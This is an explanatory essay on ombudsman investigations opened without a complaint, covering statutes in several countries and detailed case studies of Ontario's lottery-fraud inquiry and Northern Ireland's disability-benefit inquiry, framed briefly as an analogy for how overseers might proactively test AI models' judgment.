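# Ombudsman investigations opened without a complaint, and their use as a model for finding systematic flaws in AI judgment

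## What an ombudsman is and how an inquiry can begin without a complaint

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates how public bodies treat people and who can normally recommend a remedy but not order one. Most investigations start when someone complains that an authority has treated them badly, for example by concealing a medical mistake or taking a year to answer a letter about benefits. In many countries the ombudsman may also open an investigation without a complaint, which lawyers call an "own-initiative" or "own-motion" investigation. Some ombudsmen use this power to look for systematic flaws, meaning errors that recur for the same reason.

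People who oversee AI models can similarly wait for users to report bad answers, or test a model's judgment across many cases before any user complains. Ombudsmen have handled complaints for two centuries and have argued for decades about inquiries opened without a complaint, so their record offers some evidence on which approach finds recurring errors.

### The office and its powers

Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman under its constitution of 1809, and Lars Augustin Mannerheim took up the post in 1810. Like his successors, he answered to parliament, not to the government. According to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), four ombudsmen now check that courts and public authorities follow the law. They can still prosecute an official who commits a crime by disregarding the duties of the post, a power that most ombudsman offices founded later lack.

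Denmark's first ombudsman took office in 1955, and the Danish office became the usual model for countries that adopted the idea later. The Canadian province of Ontario followed in 1975. Its ombudsman at first covered only provincial government bodies. The office began covering municipalities, universities and school boards in 2016 (Ombudsman Ontario, *Ontario Ombudsman issues end-of-term report on historic decade of promoting fairness*, 2026), and children's aid societies in 2019.

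An ombudsman differs from a journalist or a campaigning charity chiefly in the evidence the law lets the office obtain. Sweden's constitution gives the ombudsmen access to the minutes and documents of courts and authorities, and lets them sit in on deliberations. Ontario's ombudsman can summon witnesses and examine them on oath. The ombudsman uses this evidence to decide whether there was maladministration, which means faulty administration such as delay, unfairness or ignoring relevant facts, whether or not it broke the law. Richard Crossman, the minister who presented the British ombudsman bill to the House of Commons in 1966, included bias, neglect, incompetence and arbitrariness among his examples.

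An ombudsman's finding usually leads to a recommendation. The Danish ombudsman may criticise an authority and recommend that it reopen a case, but he "cannot himself make decisions" (Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman, *About the Ombudsman*). The Ombudsman Association is the professional body for schemes in the UK and Ireland. Its *Call for evidence* (2026), a submission to a review of England's ombudsmen, argues that an authority should still have to accept the ombudsman's findings of fact and of maladministration, but be free to reject the recommendations if it can give a cogent reason. The best-known exception is South Africa's Public Protector, whose decisions are binding and have repeatedly been fought in court by the government.

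### How an inquiry starts and what it looks for

An own-initiative investigation is one that an ombudsman opens without a complaint, while a systemic investigation looks for the common cause of errors in many cases. The International Ombudsman Institute (IOI), the worldwide association of ombudsman offices, says in its good-practice guide, *Own Initiative Investigations* (2018), that most own-initiative investigations have a systemic component. The guide also uses "own initiative" more loosely, for any fairly large investigation, particularly a systemic one, whether or not a complaint prompted it.

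Since either kind of start can go with either kind of target, there are four combinations, and real examples exist of each.

An ombudsman usually investigates a complaint about one person's treatment. In 2026 England's health ombudsman closed an investigation into the care of a young woman from Liverpool. Hospital staff had injected adrenaline into her vein when it was prescribed for injection into muscle, and she needed intensive care. The hospital group denied the error and did not investigate it thoroughly, but it agreed to review its actions after the ombudsman's investigation.

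Complaints can also lead to a systemic investigation. The Liverpool case was one of several in which the same ombudsman found that hospitals had not been open with patients after a mistake, although the law has required such openness for more than a decade. In November 2026, the Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (2026) announced an inquiry into why these failures keep happening across the health service. The inquiry will draw on clinicians, regulators and patient groups as well as the complaints.

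An own-initiative investigation may concern a single case. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Own-initiative investigations* lists "investigations of specific cases" alongside general ones. This option is useful in Ireland, where an employee who reports wrongdoing inside a public body and wishes to stay anonymous is not legally a complainant, so the ombudsman can pursue the matter only on her own initiative.

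The fourth combination, own-initiative and systemic, is what most people have in mind when they discuss the power. The Ombudsman Association's example is an inquiry into homelessness services by the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, which had received no complaints about homelessness. Its investigators found systemic maladministration. People were suffering injustice but did not know their rights, did not understand them, or could not take a complaint further.

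Some own-initiative investigations are prompted by complaints. *Own-motion investigations by Ombudsmen* (McCaffrey, 2014), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes an Irish inquiry into nursing-home care for the elderly. It was legally an own-initiative investigation, but the ombudsman opened it because of what she called "a persistent stream of complaints" over several years. In Wales, the ombudsman can use the own-initiative power to extend an investigation of one person's complaint to other cases of the same kind, which makes it a widened investigation.

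These borderline cases matter for any comparison between the two approaches. An office that counts the Irish inquiry as own-initiative is legally correct, but complaints had already pointed to the problem. Counting own-initiative investigations will therefore tend to overstate how many flaws came to light without complaints. The Welsh homelessness inquiry is better evidence of a flaw found that way because there were no complaints on file.

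### What the law requires before an ombudsman may begin

The broadest statutes set almost no conditions on opening an investigation without a complaint. Under section 17 of the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *The Ombudsman Act*, the ombudsman "may take up a matter for investigation on his own initiative" and may also carry out general investigations of an authority. The Government of Ontario's *Ombudsman Act* (1990) allows the ombudsman to investigate on a complaint or "of the Ombudsman's own motion". The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Summary of the Annual Report 2002* describes a similar freedom. In Sweden, Chief Parliamentary Ombudsman Erik Nymansson writes that he and his colleagues decide for themselves what they review, how and when, although complaints prompted more than 99 per cent of their supervisory cases in 2025.

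The newer British laws are much more restrictive. The table compares their tests with those of Ireland and the European Ombudsman, who oversees the institutions of the European Union.

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | What must hold before an investigation without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Constitutional office created in 1809 | The ombudsmen choose what to review |
| Denmark | Ombudsman Act, section 17 | The ombudsman's discretion |
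| Finland | Parliamentary Ombudsman Act 2002 | The ombudsman's discretion |
| Ontario | Ombudsman Act, section 14(2) | The ombudsman's discretion |
| European Union | Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 228 | The ombudsman "finds grounds"; the facts are not, and have not been, the subject of legal proceedings |
| Ireland | Ombudsman Act 1980, section 4(3)(b) | An investigation appears warranted in all the circumstances |
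| Northern Ireland | Public Services Ombudsman Act 2016, sections 8 and 9 | Reasonable suspicion of systemic maladministration or, in health and social care, of systemic injustice arising from professional judgement; regard to published criteria |
| Wales | Public Services Ombudsman (Wales) Act 2019 | Regard to the public interest; reasonable suspicion of systemic maladministration; consultation; regard to published criteria |

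According to the *Public Services Ombudsman Act (Northern Ireland) 2016 Explanatory Notes* (2016), reasonable suspicion is the key difference between an own-initiative investigation and an ordinary complaint investigation. The suspected fault must be systemic, so the Northern Irish ombudsman cannot use the power for one person's case, however serious. On the wording of the Act, the ombudsman also needs grounds for suspicion before opening an investigation, and cannot open one simply to find out whether something is wrong. Where nobody has complained, those grounds have to come from another source. Complaints may still supply them, because the Act allows an own-initiative investigation even where people have complained, including where their complaints failed to meet the procedural rules.

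Denmark's Act has no such requirement. The Danish office says a general investigation might examine, for example, whether an authority interprets and applies a particular legal provision correctly, which an ombudsman can ask without suspecting an error. It is less clear how much this difference matters in practice, because an ombudsman with a small staff will seldom begin a large inquiry without evidence, even if the statute allows it.

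The conditions in Wales resemble those in Northern Ireland, but the ombudsman also has a duty to consult. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales explains that the office asks regulators for their views, partly to avoid duplicating their work, and sometimes asks the wider public too. Its factsheet uses "widespread" to describe maladministration where the Act uses "systemic". The words don't mean quite the same thing, since many offices can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons, but a widespread fault is at least a reason to look for a common cause.

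Even a broad statute does not always prevent disputes over an ombudsman's authority. During the Irish nursing-home inquiry, the Department of Health disputed the ombudsman's authority to look beyond the complaints before her. She replied that asking why problems recur was part of her job, and that parliament had made this clear in 1980 when it let ombudsmen start investigations on their own initiative.

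### How common the power is

In a survey that its guide dates to 2014, the IOI asked its members whether they had this power. Of the 28 offices that replied, 20 had it. The sample is small and self-selected, so the proportion is only a rough estimate for offices worldwide, but the IOI's later guide also describes the power as a feature of most ombudsman schemes.

Ombudsman offices that can investigate without a complaint report using this power at very different rates. Among the offices that kept separate figures, the number of own-initiative investigations in a single year ranged from none to 551, and most reported between 20 and 40. McCaffrey found that Alberta's ombudsman had launched 72 in total since 1967, fewer than two a year. The offices almost certainly count different things. The total of 551 probably includes many small inquiries into single cases, whereas Alberta's dedicated team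 was set up for in-depth systemic work.

In March 2019 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted 25 non-binding standards for ombudsman institutions, known as the Venice Principles. Under Principle 16, an ombudsman should have discretion to investigate on a complaint or on his or her own initiative, with due regard to other available administrative remedies. The same principle includes an enforceable right to see all relevant documents and a power to interview officials. It does not require suspicion of a systemic fault, so the British tests are stricter.

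### The British exceptions

In 2014, no public-sector ombudsman in Northern Ireland, Scotland or Wales could start an inquiry without a complaint, and McCaffrey wrote that year that British ombudsmen were unusual in this respect. Northern Ireland and Wales have since changed their laws to allow such inquiries, but England and Scotland have not.

The main English office, the Public Service Ombudsman, investigates complaints about the health service in England and about UK government departments. It was called the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman until 1 October 2026, and its legal powers did not change with its name, as it explains in *A new name for a new chapter*. Rob Behrens, who then headed the office, said in February 2024 that he had "long called for" own-initiative powers (*Ombudsman Rob Behrens comments on publication of Times Health Commission report*). A citizen with a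 complaint about a government department must first persuade a member of Parliament to pass it on. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which covers English councils and care providers, also needs a complaint to begin an investigation, but since a 2007 amendment it may pursue injustice to other people that comes to light during one.

Local Government Lawyer's *Government to press ahead with plans for single public services ombudsman* reported that an earlier government plan to merge the English offices would have left out the own-initiative power. The question is now open again. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises on standards in public life, chose the role of public-sector ombudsmen for its first review. One idea it consulted on was letting the government direct the ombudsman to investigate a systemic failure. The Ombudsman Association objected that a body under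 the ombudsman's scrutiny should have no control over the ombudsman, and that the own-initiative power would make such directions unnecessary.

In its *Ombudsman Review* update of 2 November 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission praised the results in Wales and Northern Ireland of the power to investigate without a complaint, but warned against diverting staff from individual complaints. It plans to publish its recommendations in February 2027. Any change would then need the government's support and, most likely, new legislation.

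Scotland is at a similar stage. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman has told the Scottish Parliament that she may investigate only complaints people bring to her. A parliamentary committee that reviewed Scotland's watchdogs in 2025 recommended giving her the power to act on her own initiative in the public interest, according to Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee recommends against creating more SPCB-supported bodies*. This was still a proposal in July 2026, when the parliamentary motion *Scottish Public Services Ombudsman* (Slater, 2026) called on the Scottish Government and the relevant committees to bring the change forward.

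## How a systemic investigation is carried out

When an ombudsman investigates one complaint, the complainant's letter and the authority's reply show what the dispute is about. Investigators looking for a systematic flaw have no such papers to start from, so they have to decide what to ask, whose files to read and what would count as a fault, without simply collecting cases that confirm their suspicion. The IOI describes the usual steps in its 2018 guide. Investigators followed most of them in two large cases, on lottery prizes in Ontario and on a disability benefit in Northern Ireland.

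### Opening the investigation

Once the ombudsman has a topic, they first narrow the question. The IOI's rule of thumb is "Big enough to matter, small enough to win", because a narrow question needs less time and fewer staff.

The ombudsman then writes to the head of the authority, setting out the investigation's legal basis, reasons and scope, often as terms of reference. The authority can see from the written scope what it must answer for, and investigators can refer to it if an official later objects that a request is unrelated to the inquiry.

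The Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman (NIPSO) sends an earlier letter as well. According to the office's leaflet on own-initiative investigations, this "investigation proposal" gives the reasons for investigating, and the public body may reply with evidence against going ahead, for example that it has already planned improvements. The exchange can prevent an unnecessary investigation, but it also warns the body in advance, which is a drawback if anyone there might alter or destroy records.

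Investigators may ask the authority to appoint a liaison officer who knows the subject and can speak for the organisation. Without one, they can lose weeks finding out who holds which records. But a liaison officer who handles every request can end up controlling what the investigators see. The IOI warns against this and advises ombudsmen to keep the right to contact anyone they choose.

An ombudsman may also announce the investigation publicly. Ireland's ombudsman did so when examining how public hospitals handle complaints, and invited submissions from people who had never contacted the office. An announcement can also bring forward whistle-blowers, so the IOI suggests explaining at the outset how far the office can protect their identity. The response can be overwhelming. One office received 3,500 new complaints within four weeks of announcing an inquiry into property taxes. People who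 respond to an announcement are unlikely to be typical, so their accounts are useful for learning what can go wrong but are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

### Gathering the evidence

An investigation plan lists the questions, the evidence and where to find it, the staff, the likely obstacles and the target dates. It also sets the order of work, which affects what investigators can learn. If they interview officials before reading the files, they may hear only how the system is supposed to work, because they can't yet ask about particular entries.

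The plan is also the main protection against scope creep, where an investigation keeps growing as new problems come to light. Each addition may be sensible, but together they can delay the report while the original fault continues to harm people. The IOI suggests that it may be better to finish the original work before taking up new issues, unless there are compelling reasons to include them. This can be hard to decide, because a new issue sometimes turns out to be the cause of the original one.

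Investigators then gather documents and data, using legal powers if necessary. NIPSO has the same powers as the High Court to obtain documents and examine witnesses. Documents are valuable because officials mostly wrote them before they knew an ombudsman would read them. They can also be numerous. In one case that British Columbia's legislature referred to its ombudsperson, the office collected and reviewed 4.7 million files.

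Nobody can read every case in a large benefits programme, so investigators may draw a file sample, a set of past cases that they check against a standard. A common checklist keeps the results from depending on who read which file. The choice of cases matters even more. Investigators can use a random sample of all decisions to estimate how common an error is, whereas a sample of overturned decisions can show them how decisions go wrong but not how often.

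Interviews help fill gaps in the files, and site visits help show whether practice differs from the written procedures. When the subject is technical, an outside expert can catch mistakes that the investigators would miss.

The team also needs a standard for judging what it finds. NIPSO's *PIP and the Value of Further Evidence* (2021) used the Principles of Good Administration, which England's health and parliamentary ombudsman had published in 2009. Under the six principles, a public body should make correct decisions, adapt its service to the people who use it, explain its actions openly, treat people fairly, remedy its mistakes and keep improving. A standard that predates the investigation makes it harder to call a result maladministration just because it is disappointing, though principles this broad still leave a lot to the ombudsman's judgement.

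### The draft, the report and the follow-up

Before publishing, the ombudsman normally shows the authority a draft. In Northern Ireland the law requires this where there is evidence of systemic maladministration, and anyone who appears to have taken part in it must also have a chance to comment. The authority can then correct factual errors, but it can also press for softer criticism, so the ombudsman has to distinguish factual corrections from objections to the criticism.

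The IOI recommends that one person write the report and another review it. The team should remove any fact it cannot confirm and adjust any finding that relied on it. Publishing the report lets outsiders judge the evidence. Publication is most useful if an ombudsman also publishes when an investigation finds nothing wrong, and Margaret Kelly, Northern Ireland's ombudsman, wrote that she would have published in that case.

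The last step is to check whether the authority has acted on the recommendations. An authority can accept a recommendation and then change very little. Kelly found that some of the improvements the benefits department reported after earlier reviews were superficial.

### Who does the work

In most ombudsman offices, caseworkers carry out systemic investigations while also handling ordinary complaints. They probably know better than anyone which problems keep coming back, but a rush of new complaints can leave them little time for the systemic investigation.

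A few offices have a dedicated team. Hong Kong's ombudsman has two, and Ontario's has the Special Ombudsman Response Team (SORT). SORT investigators handle systemic and own-initiative work, while colleagues in the general section resolve individual complaints. The two groups work closely together. The IOI sees a clear advantage in this model because the ombudsman knows how many staff each investigation needs and how many investigations the office can manage in a year.

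The IOI gives no figures on which model produces better investigations. In its 2014 survey, most offices took six months on average to finish an own-initiative investigation. A dedicated team does not guarantee speed. SORT completed the lottery inquiry in five months, but NIPSO, which also has a dedicated team, took two years to get from the terms of reference to the report in its benefits inquiry.

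### Lottery prizes in Ontario

In July 2001 Bob Edmonds, a 78-year-old regular player, took his lottery tickets to a shop in Coboconk, Ontario, to have them checked. The terminal played its winning jingle twice, but the clerk gave him only a free ticket. She and her husband, who owned the shop, then claimed a $250,000 prize with his ticket. The Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation (OLG), the public body that runs the lottery, had doubts about her story but paid. Edmonds sued, and OLG spent $429,600 on legal costs before settling with him for $200,000 in 2005.

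The fifth estate, a Canadian television programme, broadcast Edmonds's story on 25 October 2006. It also featured a statistician, Jeffrey Rosenthal, who had concluded that lottery ticket sellers were winning far more major prizes than luck could explain. The Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation (OLG) called the Edmonds case an isolated incident. The next day André Marin, then Ontario's ombudsman, opened his first own-initiative investigation, into how well OLG protected players from theft and how it handled their complaints.

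According to *A Game of Trust* (Marin, 2007), SORT formally interviewed 28 OLG employees and spoke to seven more by telephone. It also interviewed former staff and retailers, contacted lotteries elsewhere, and reviewed more than 53 boxes of documents. More than 400 people complained to the ombudsman after he announced the investigation, and the team interviewed 25 of them in detail, as well as Edmonds.

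The ombudsman's access to documents made a difference. The fifth estate had repeatedly asked OLG to break down "insider wins" by type of retailer, and OLG had refused. Marin, by contrast, praised OLG's "exemplary co-operation". He may have changed his mind later, since *Ontario may need to consider banning lotto retailers from playing, says watchdog* (2009), a news story reposted on a blog, reports that he concluded OLG had not been as open as it could have been. A reposted story is weak evidence, but the problem is real, because investigators cannot easily tell what an authority has withheld.

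The documents they did receive refuted the claim that Edmonds's case was isolated. In August 2004 an OLG manager had briefed executives on five suspicious prize claims from the previous two years. OLG had refused only one of them, after the retailer confessed to the police that he had found the ticket. The largest of the other four was for $12.5 million. The claimant stated in a declaration that she had no brother and no connection with any retailer. OLG then discovered that her brother was the retailer who had generated the ticket, but paid her anyway after the ticket expired.

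Marin also found that OLG had responded to these cases by checking less. When the manager told the chief executive that the $12.5 million claim troubled him, the chief executive's reply included "Sometimes you hold your nose". A vice-president had already suspended investigations of insider wins. OLG's investigators looked into two of the 31 major prizes that insiders won in the 2005–06 financial year. Managers were also preparing to exempt retailers from the insider policy, and postponed the plan only after journalists began asking questions.

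Between 2001 and October 2006, OLG received 21,995 complaints, 722 of them about alleged fraud by retailers. The staff who answered these calls also sold lottery products and supported the retailers. They typically treated callers as responsible for their own losses, and OLG had no way to track how many complaints each retailer had received. One customer's complaint was the third of its kind against the same retailer. Staff passed it to a sales representative, and the records contain nothing further about it.

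Taking complaints more seriously would probably not have been enough for OLG to uncover the fraud. After the broadcast, its investigations department received 591 complaints of retailer fraud, compared with 64 complaints about retailers' integrity and improper prizes in the whole previous financial year. It found signs of fraud in only two of the 591, both for small sums. OLG had an interest in a low count, so this is not an independent result, but it suggests that many complaints were mistaken or impossible to prove. A player whose retailer pockets a winning ticket may have no evidence of the theft and may never find out about it.

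Marin could not establish how much retailers had stolen. OLG's figures showed that insiders had won 214 of 5,713 major prizes between 1999 and July 2006, or 3.7 per cent, worth about $100 million. The statistician Marin hired explained that in a fair lottery, insiders' share of the prizes should match their share of the spending on tickets. OLG could not make that comparison because it did not know how many insiders there were or what they spent.

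The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Rosenthal assumed 36,050 retail workers, each spending 1.5 times as much as the average adult, and found that they had won about 5.7 times as often as expected. With OLG's estimate of 140,217 workers, the same calculation gives roughly 1.5 times. If retailers also spent 1.9 times as much as the public, as a market survey for OLG estimated, the figure falls to about 1.2.

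Insider wins look more suspicious in instant games, such as scratch cards. Rosenthal first estimated that insiders won these prizes 15 times as often as expected. Under OLG's more favourable assumptions, they still won about three times as often as expected. OLG's researchers argued that retailers prefer games with better odds, which might explain some of the gap. Rosenthal thought OLG's count of workers was inflated, and Marin considered it little more than a guess.

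The investigation showed that OLG knew about probable thefts and kept paying, but investigators could not determine the extent of the thefts. In the Ontario Ombudsman's *Edited transcript of press conference by Ombudsman André Marin* (2007), Marin says his team pieced together five false claims, worth about $15 million, in 90 days. The office's later update, *A Game of Trust* (2009), still says the full extent of the dishonesty is impossible to determine from OLG's sparse records.

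Marin made 23 recommendations. The most important was to move the supervision of retailers to an independent regulator, because OLG could not be expected both to earn money through them and to police them. He also called for criminal-record checks on retailers and a formal process for deciding disputed claims. When he presented the report, Marin announced that the government and OLG had accepted all the recommendations. The fifth estate reports that the following day the minister responsible for lotteries ordered a police investigation of the $12.5 million claim and other insider wins.

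Within weeks of the broadcast, before the report came out, OLG had committed to lowering the threshold for investigating insider wins from $50,000 to $10,000 and to giving players machines to check their own tickets. Both the journalists and the ombudsman deserve credit for these changes. OLG's *Summary Report to the Ombudsman* (2008) covers its work on 60 recommendations from Marin and from KPMG, the audit firm it had hired after the broadcast.

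### Personal Independence Payment in Northern Ireland

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people of working age with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. In Northern Ireland the Department for Communities decides who receives it, but a private contractor, Capita, assesses how a claimant's condition affects them. In June 2019 NIPSO opened its first own-initiative investigation, into the use of "further evidence" in this process. This means evidence beyond the application form and the face-to-face assessment, such as a report from the claimant's doctor.

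A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department to reconsider it, and may then appeal to a tribunal. When an appeal arrives, the Department reviews the claim again. If it raises the award, the appeal may "lapse" without a hearing. In January 2019, the Department told NIPSO that new evidence explained why 422 appeals had lapsed, and that it found the low number of complaints reassuring.

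NIPSO drew its sample to test those two statements. The investigators obtained the last 100 claims with lapsed appeals registered from June 2018 onwards, and 53 complaints that had been through every internal stage. From these they analysed the claims of 100 people, 51 from the first group and 49 from the second. They read the paper and electronic records, listened to recordings of some telephone calls, and completed a checklist for each person.

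As well as reading the files, the team visited offices from the post room to the appeals section, observed Capita's assessments, and met advice groups and charities. A specialist in public law reviewed the method. NIPSO then sent the draft to the Department and asked it to coordinate a response with Capita. This was practical, but it gave the Department a role in Capita's response to a draft that criticised how the Department supervised Capita.

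The lapsed appeals were a good test of the Department's explanation. If new evidence had changed the decisions, the files should have contained information that officials could not have had earlier. Kelly found that the supposedly new evidence, or the person who could supply it, had often been available from the start. In one case the Department refused a claimant with schizophrenia, then offered an award based on information in a second letter from a psychiatrist. The first letter, which Capita had received before the assessment, made the same points.

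The files also showed who had gathered the evidence, and when.

| Stage of the claim | Claims in the sample | Claimant provided further evidence | Capita or the Department requested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 100 | 50% | Not applicable |
| Initial review by Capita | 100 | Not applicable | 35% |
| Assessment (96 face to face, 4 on paper) | 100 | 8% | 2% |
| First decision | 100 | 5% | 0% |
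| Reconsideration | 99 | 79% | 0% |
| Departmental review of an appeal that lapsed | 56 | 66% | 4% |

Capita's assessors asked for further evidence at the initial review in only 35 cases. The reason they most often recorded for not asking was that the evidence was unlikely to arrive in time. Capita also considered the number of completed reports and the speed of submission when it awarded bonuses. Many claimants received letters wrongly stating that Capita had contacted all the health professionals they had listed, so they had little reason to send the evidence themselves until after a refusal.

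A single complaint could have exposed one of these omissions, and some claimants did complain. One person with diabetic neuropathy objected that nobody had asked for further evidence, although the application named six health professionals. The Department replied that Capita had confirmed investigating the issues. In other cases, the standard reply was that requesting evidence was a clinical decision for the assessor.

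Either reply might be reasonable in one case, since an assessor may well have enough evidence already. The replies were unconvincing because the same omission recurred across the files, assessors gave the same reason for it, and the Department seldom checked whether the decision had been sound. NIPSO still investigates PIP complaints one at a time, and NIPSO (2023) reports on one claimant's complaint about how the Department handled his claim. Such an investigation can establish whether officials treated him properly, but not whether they made the same mistake with other people.

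Kelly concluded that there was systemic maladministration. Under NIPSO's definition, maladministration is systemic if the same failing has occurred repeatedly and is likely to recur unless corrected, or if a series of failings runs through the process. The sample easily meets this test, which does not require the fault to appear in most cases.

The sample does not show how common the fault was among the more than 250,000 claims registered since 2016, because 91 of the 100 people in it had appealed. It includes almost no claimants who accepted a refusal and gave up, although a complaint-driven review is most likely to overlook these people. It also leaves out most of those who received the right award at once. Capita's revised figures for August 2019 to April 2020 show written requests in about 25 per cent of all cases, which differs from the rate in the sample.

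The investigators also had no comparison group of claims that the Department had decided correctly the first time. Without one, they could not say how many refusals would have become awards if the assessors had asked for more evidence. Kelly used the Department's statistics to estimate that at least 21,853 claimants had not received their eventual award at the earliest possible point. That figure is the sum of 13,040 reconsiderations that led to a new award and 8,813 successful appeals. Anyone who gained at both stages may be counted twice, and some awards may have changed for reasons unrelated to further evidence.

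The report made 33 recommendations. Kelly asked the Department to tell claimants clearly who was responsible for gathering evidence, and to deal with any time limits or bonuses that discouraged assessors from requesting it. Kelly also recommended that the Department's own decision-makers question an assessor's opinion when other evidence contradicts it, and explain their reasons properly in decision letters.

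NIPSO required an action plan by the end of 2021 and met the Department monthly, according to its September 2021 update. In NIPSO's follow-up report, *PIP and the Value of Further Evidence* (2023), Kelly welcomed "considerable action" but wanted more. NIPSO's summary of the report mentions a better process for investigating complaints about further evidence. However, decision letters were still hard to understand, and claimants still could not tell whether anyone would contact their doctors. The Department's data on further evidence also needed more work, which made it harder to judge whether the original fault had become less common.

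## The case for investigating without waiting for complaints

The lottery inquiry took five months and the benefits inquiry two years, and both offices could have spent that time on individual complaints. Ombudsmen who favour own-initiative work think it is worth the time. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman gives such investigations high priority, and one of the main objectives is "to identify recurring errors made by authorities". In Riksdagens justitieombudsman (2024), the Swedish edition of his annual report for 2023 as Finland's parliamentary ombudsman, Petri Jääskeläinen concluded that his office had good reason to open more own-initiative investigations.

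Some academic lawyers agree. Kirkham (2019) warned in *A manifesto for legislative reform of the ombudsman sector* that British ombudsmen could become "mass complaint-handlers" who concentrate on a narrow group of complainants, while some communities "barely appear on the complaints register".

None of them wants ombudsmen to give up complaint handling, which the Danish office calls a core function. But they give four reasons why complaints are not enough, and each depends on factual claims that could turn out to be wrong.

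### People who cannot complain

Some people cannot complain to an ombudsman, and many of them live in the care or custody of the authority that may be mistreating them. An ombudsman who acts only on complaints can't help them unless someone else complains, so the ombudsman must sometimes examine their treatment without waiting for a complaint.

Jääskeläinen writes that some people are unable or unwilling to complain, or don't realise that they can. His examples are children, older people, people with disabilities and psychiatric patients. A year earlier he also named foreigners and people deprived of their liberty, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Parliamentary Ombudsman Petri Jääskeläinen presented his annual report for 2022* (2023).

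He illustrates the point with the cells on a car ferry that sails between Finland and Sweden. His office inspected them in November 2022, the first inspection of its kind. The police had never approved the cells, although the law required their approval before the crew used them. A person locked inside had no alarm button. The detention records included two cases in which male guards had stripped women naked because they thought the women might harm themselves, which broke a rule on the sex of the guards.

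Jääskeläinen opened four own-initiative investigations and wrote to three ministries, the government of Åland, the shipping company and the guards involved. Nobody had complained about such cells, and other supervisory bodies had overlooked them.

The ferry is a good example because the people in the cells were there briefly, often in a poor state, and had no obvious person to tell. But listing vulnerable groups is not enough to make the argument, which also assumes that these people stay silent because of their situation, not because they have little to complain about. It assumes too that nobody else will complain for them, though in Finland anyone may complain about another person's treatment.

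The assumption that people in institutions rarely complain needs checking, because prisoners as a group clearly do. In Finland, criminal sanctions were among the four largest subjects of complaint in both 2022 and 2023, with 672 and 591 complaints, though some of these may have come from relatives or from people serving sentences outside prison. The 2023 report even includes decisions on complaints that children made themselves about child protection. The case for investigating without a complaint is much stronger for someone with severe dementia and no visitors than for everyone in an institution. Studies of who complains can show which groups are missing.

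### Errors the person harmed cannot see

Someone who is able to complain must still notice that something is wrong. Covert surveillance is the clearest case, because people who don't know the police are monitoring them cannot object. Jääskeläinen therefore treats inspections and own-initiative investigations as central to his oversight of surveillance and intelligence work.

Ordinary administration can hide errors too. A benefits claimant sees one decision letter, but not the files of people in the same position whom officials treated better. The claimants in Northern Ireland who were wrongly told that Capita had contacted their doctors had little reason to doubt it.

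Some errors show only in an authority's records, or when somebody compares many cases. An ombudsman has the legal power to obtain those records, and the person harmed usually does not. An ombudsman who waits for that person to complain is therefore likely to miss the error, however serious it is.

This works only if an ombudsman who can open any file also has some way of knowing which ones to open. If officials never recorded what they did, the ombudsman may be no better placed than the person harmed to find out.

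In practice, offices depend on leads. The Danish ombudsman gets them from complaints, monitoring visits, the press, and committees of practising lawyers and accountants. The committees are especially useful for finding hidden errors, because a lawyer with many clients can notice a pattern that no single client could. Jääskeläinen adds that his staff quite often find another fault while investigating a complaint. If it has no bearing on the complaint, they pursue it as an own-initiative investigation. The complainant had not noticed that fault, but the investigators might never have read the file without the complaint.

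### One inquiry instead of many

Suppose a misleading form leads officials to make hundreds of wrong decisions. An ombudsman who investigates each decision separately repeats much the same work and may leave the form in use. One inquiry that gets the form corrected helps everyone who would otherwise have received a wrong decision, including people who would never have complained. An office with few staff should therefore investigate the form. The Danish ombudsman likewise says that such investigations can help many citizens at once.

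Jääskeläinen makes a more modest and practical case. If several people complain about how the police handled a demonstration, he can close some or all of their complaints and open a single own-initiative investigation. His staff then don't have to write a separate reply to each person. The investigation may also be better, because the complainants' accounts may support one another and together make the police conduct look worse than any one account would. He can also add questions that none of the complainants raised.

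The complainants receive a copy of the decision, or can read it on the office's website if there are too many complainants. A demonstrator may still need a separate investigation if the police used their powers against them, because a finding about the whole operation may not settle whether officers treated that person lawfully.

Like the Irish nursing-home inquiry, these investigations start from complaints, so they provide little evidence of whether an ombudsman can find causes without complainants. Jääskeläinen has also noticed that press reports prompt fewer own-initiative investigations than they used to. After a story is published, several people email him complaints about it, so he no longer needs to act first.

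The more ambitious claim is that an inquiry can remove the cause of complaints before most of them arrive. This saves work only if the errors share a cause, the authority corrects it, and the inquiry takes less work than handling the complaints it prevents. Jääskeläinen gives no figures for work saved. Over ten years, his office opened an average of about 70 own-initiative investigations a year, while complaints rose from about 4,500 a year to more than 7,000.

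The increase in complaints doesn't refute the claim, because 70 investigations are few and many of the complaints probably had nothing to do with them. It also explains why the office doesn't open more investigations. The office must answer every complaint, but own-initiative investigations are optional, so when complaints increase, it cuts back on these investigations first, even though they might reduce complaints.

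### Preventing errors

A complaint usually comes after the harm, which sometimes cannot be undone. If an ombudsman can recognise a faulty rule or procedure before it has affected many people, it is better to raise the problem then. The Danish office says that its own-initiative investigations are typically forward-looking and aim partly at "preventing errors being made in the first place".

One way to do this is to follow changes in the law. The Danish ombudsman uses them, along with complaints and press coverage, to decide what to examine. He can then ask an authority how it interprets a provision. If officials have misread it, correcting them early protects the people to whom they would have misapplied it. Jääskeläinen sometimes begins more cautiously, collecting information on a subject before deciding whether to investigate. Finding the problem with the ferry cells took less foresight,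 because an inspector can see that a cell has no alarm button before anyone comes to harm in it.

People outside the ombudsman's office are also interested in prevention. A British parliamentary committee wanted to know how the ombudsman could "potentially prevent people from suffering harm or injustice in the first place". The Institute for Government's *Now is the time for the Government to empower the Ombudsman* quotes the committee in arguing for stronger investigative powers.

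This is the hardest of the four arguments to test. It assumes that an ombudsman can tell a harmful procedure from one that only looks bad on paper, and that an authority will change the procedure before there are victims to point to. Even when both are true, the prevented errors can't be counted, because they leave no case files. The best available evidence would be a fall in an authority's error rate after it changed its procedure, ideally compared with the rate at authorities that did not change theirs.

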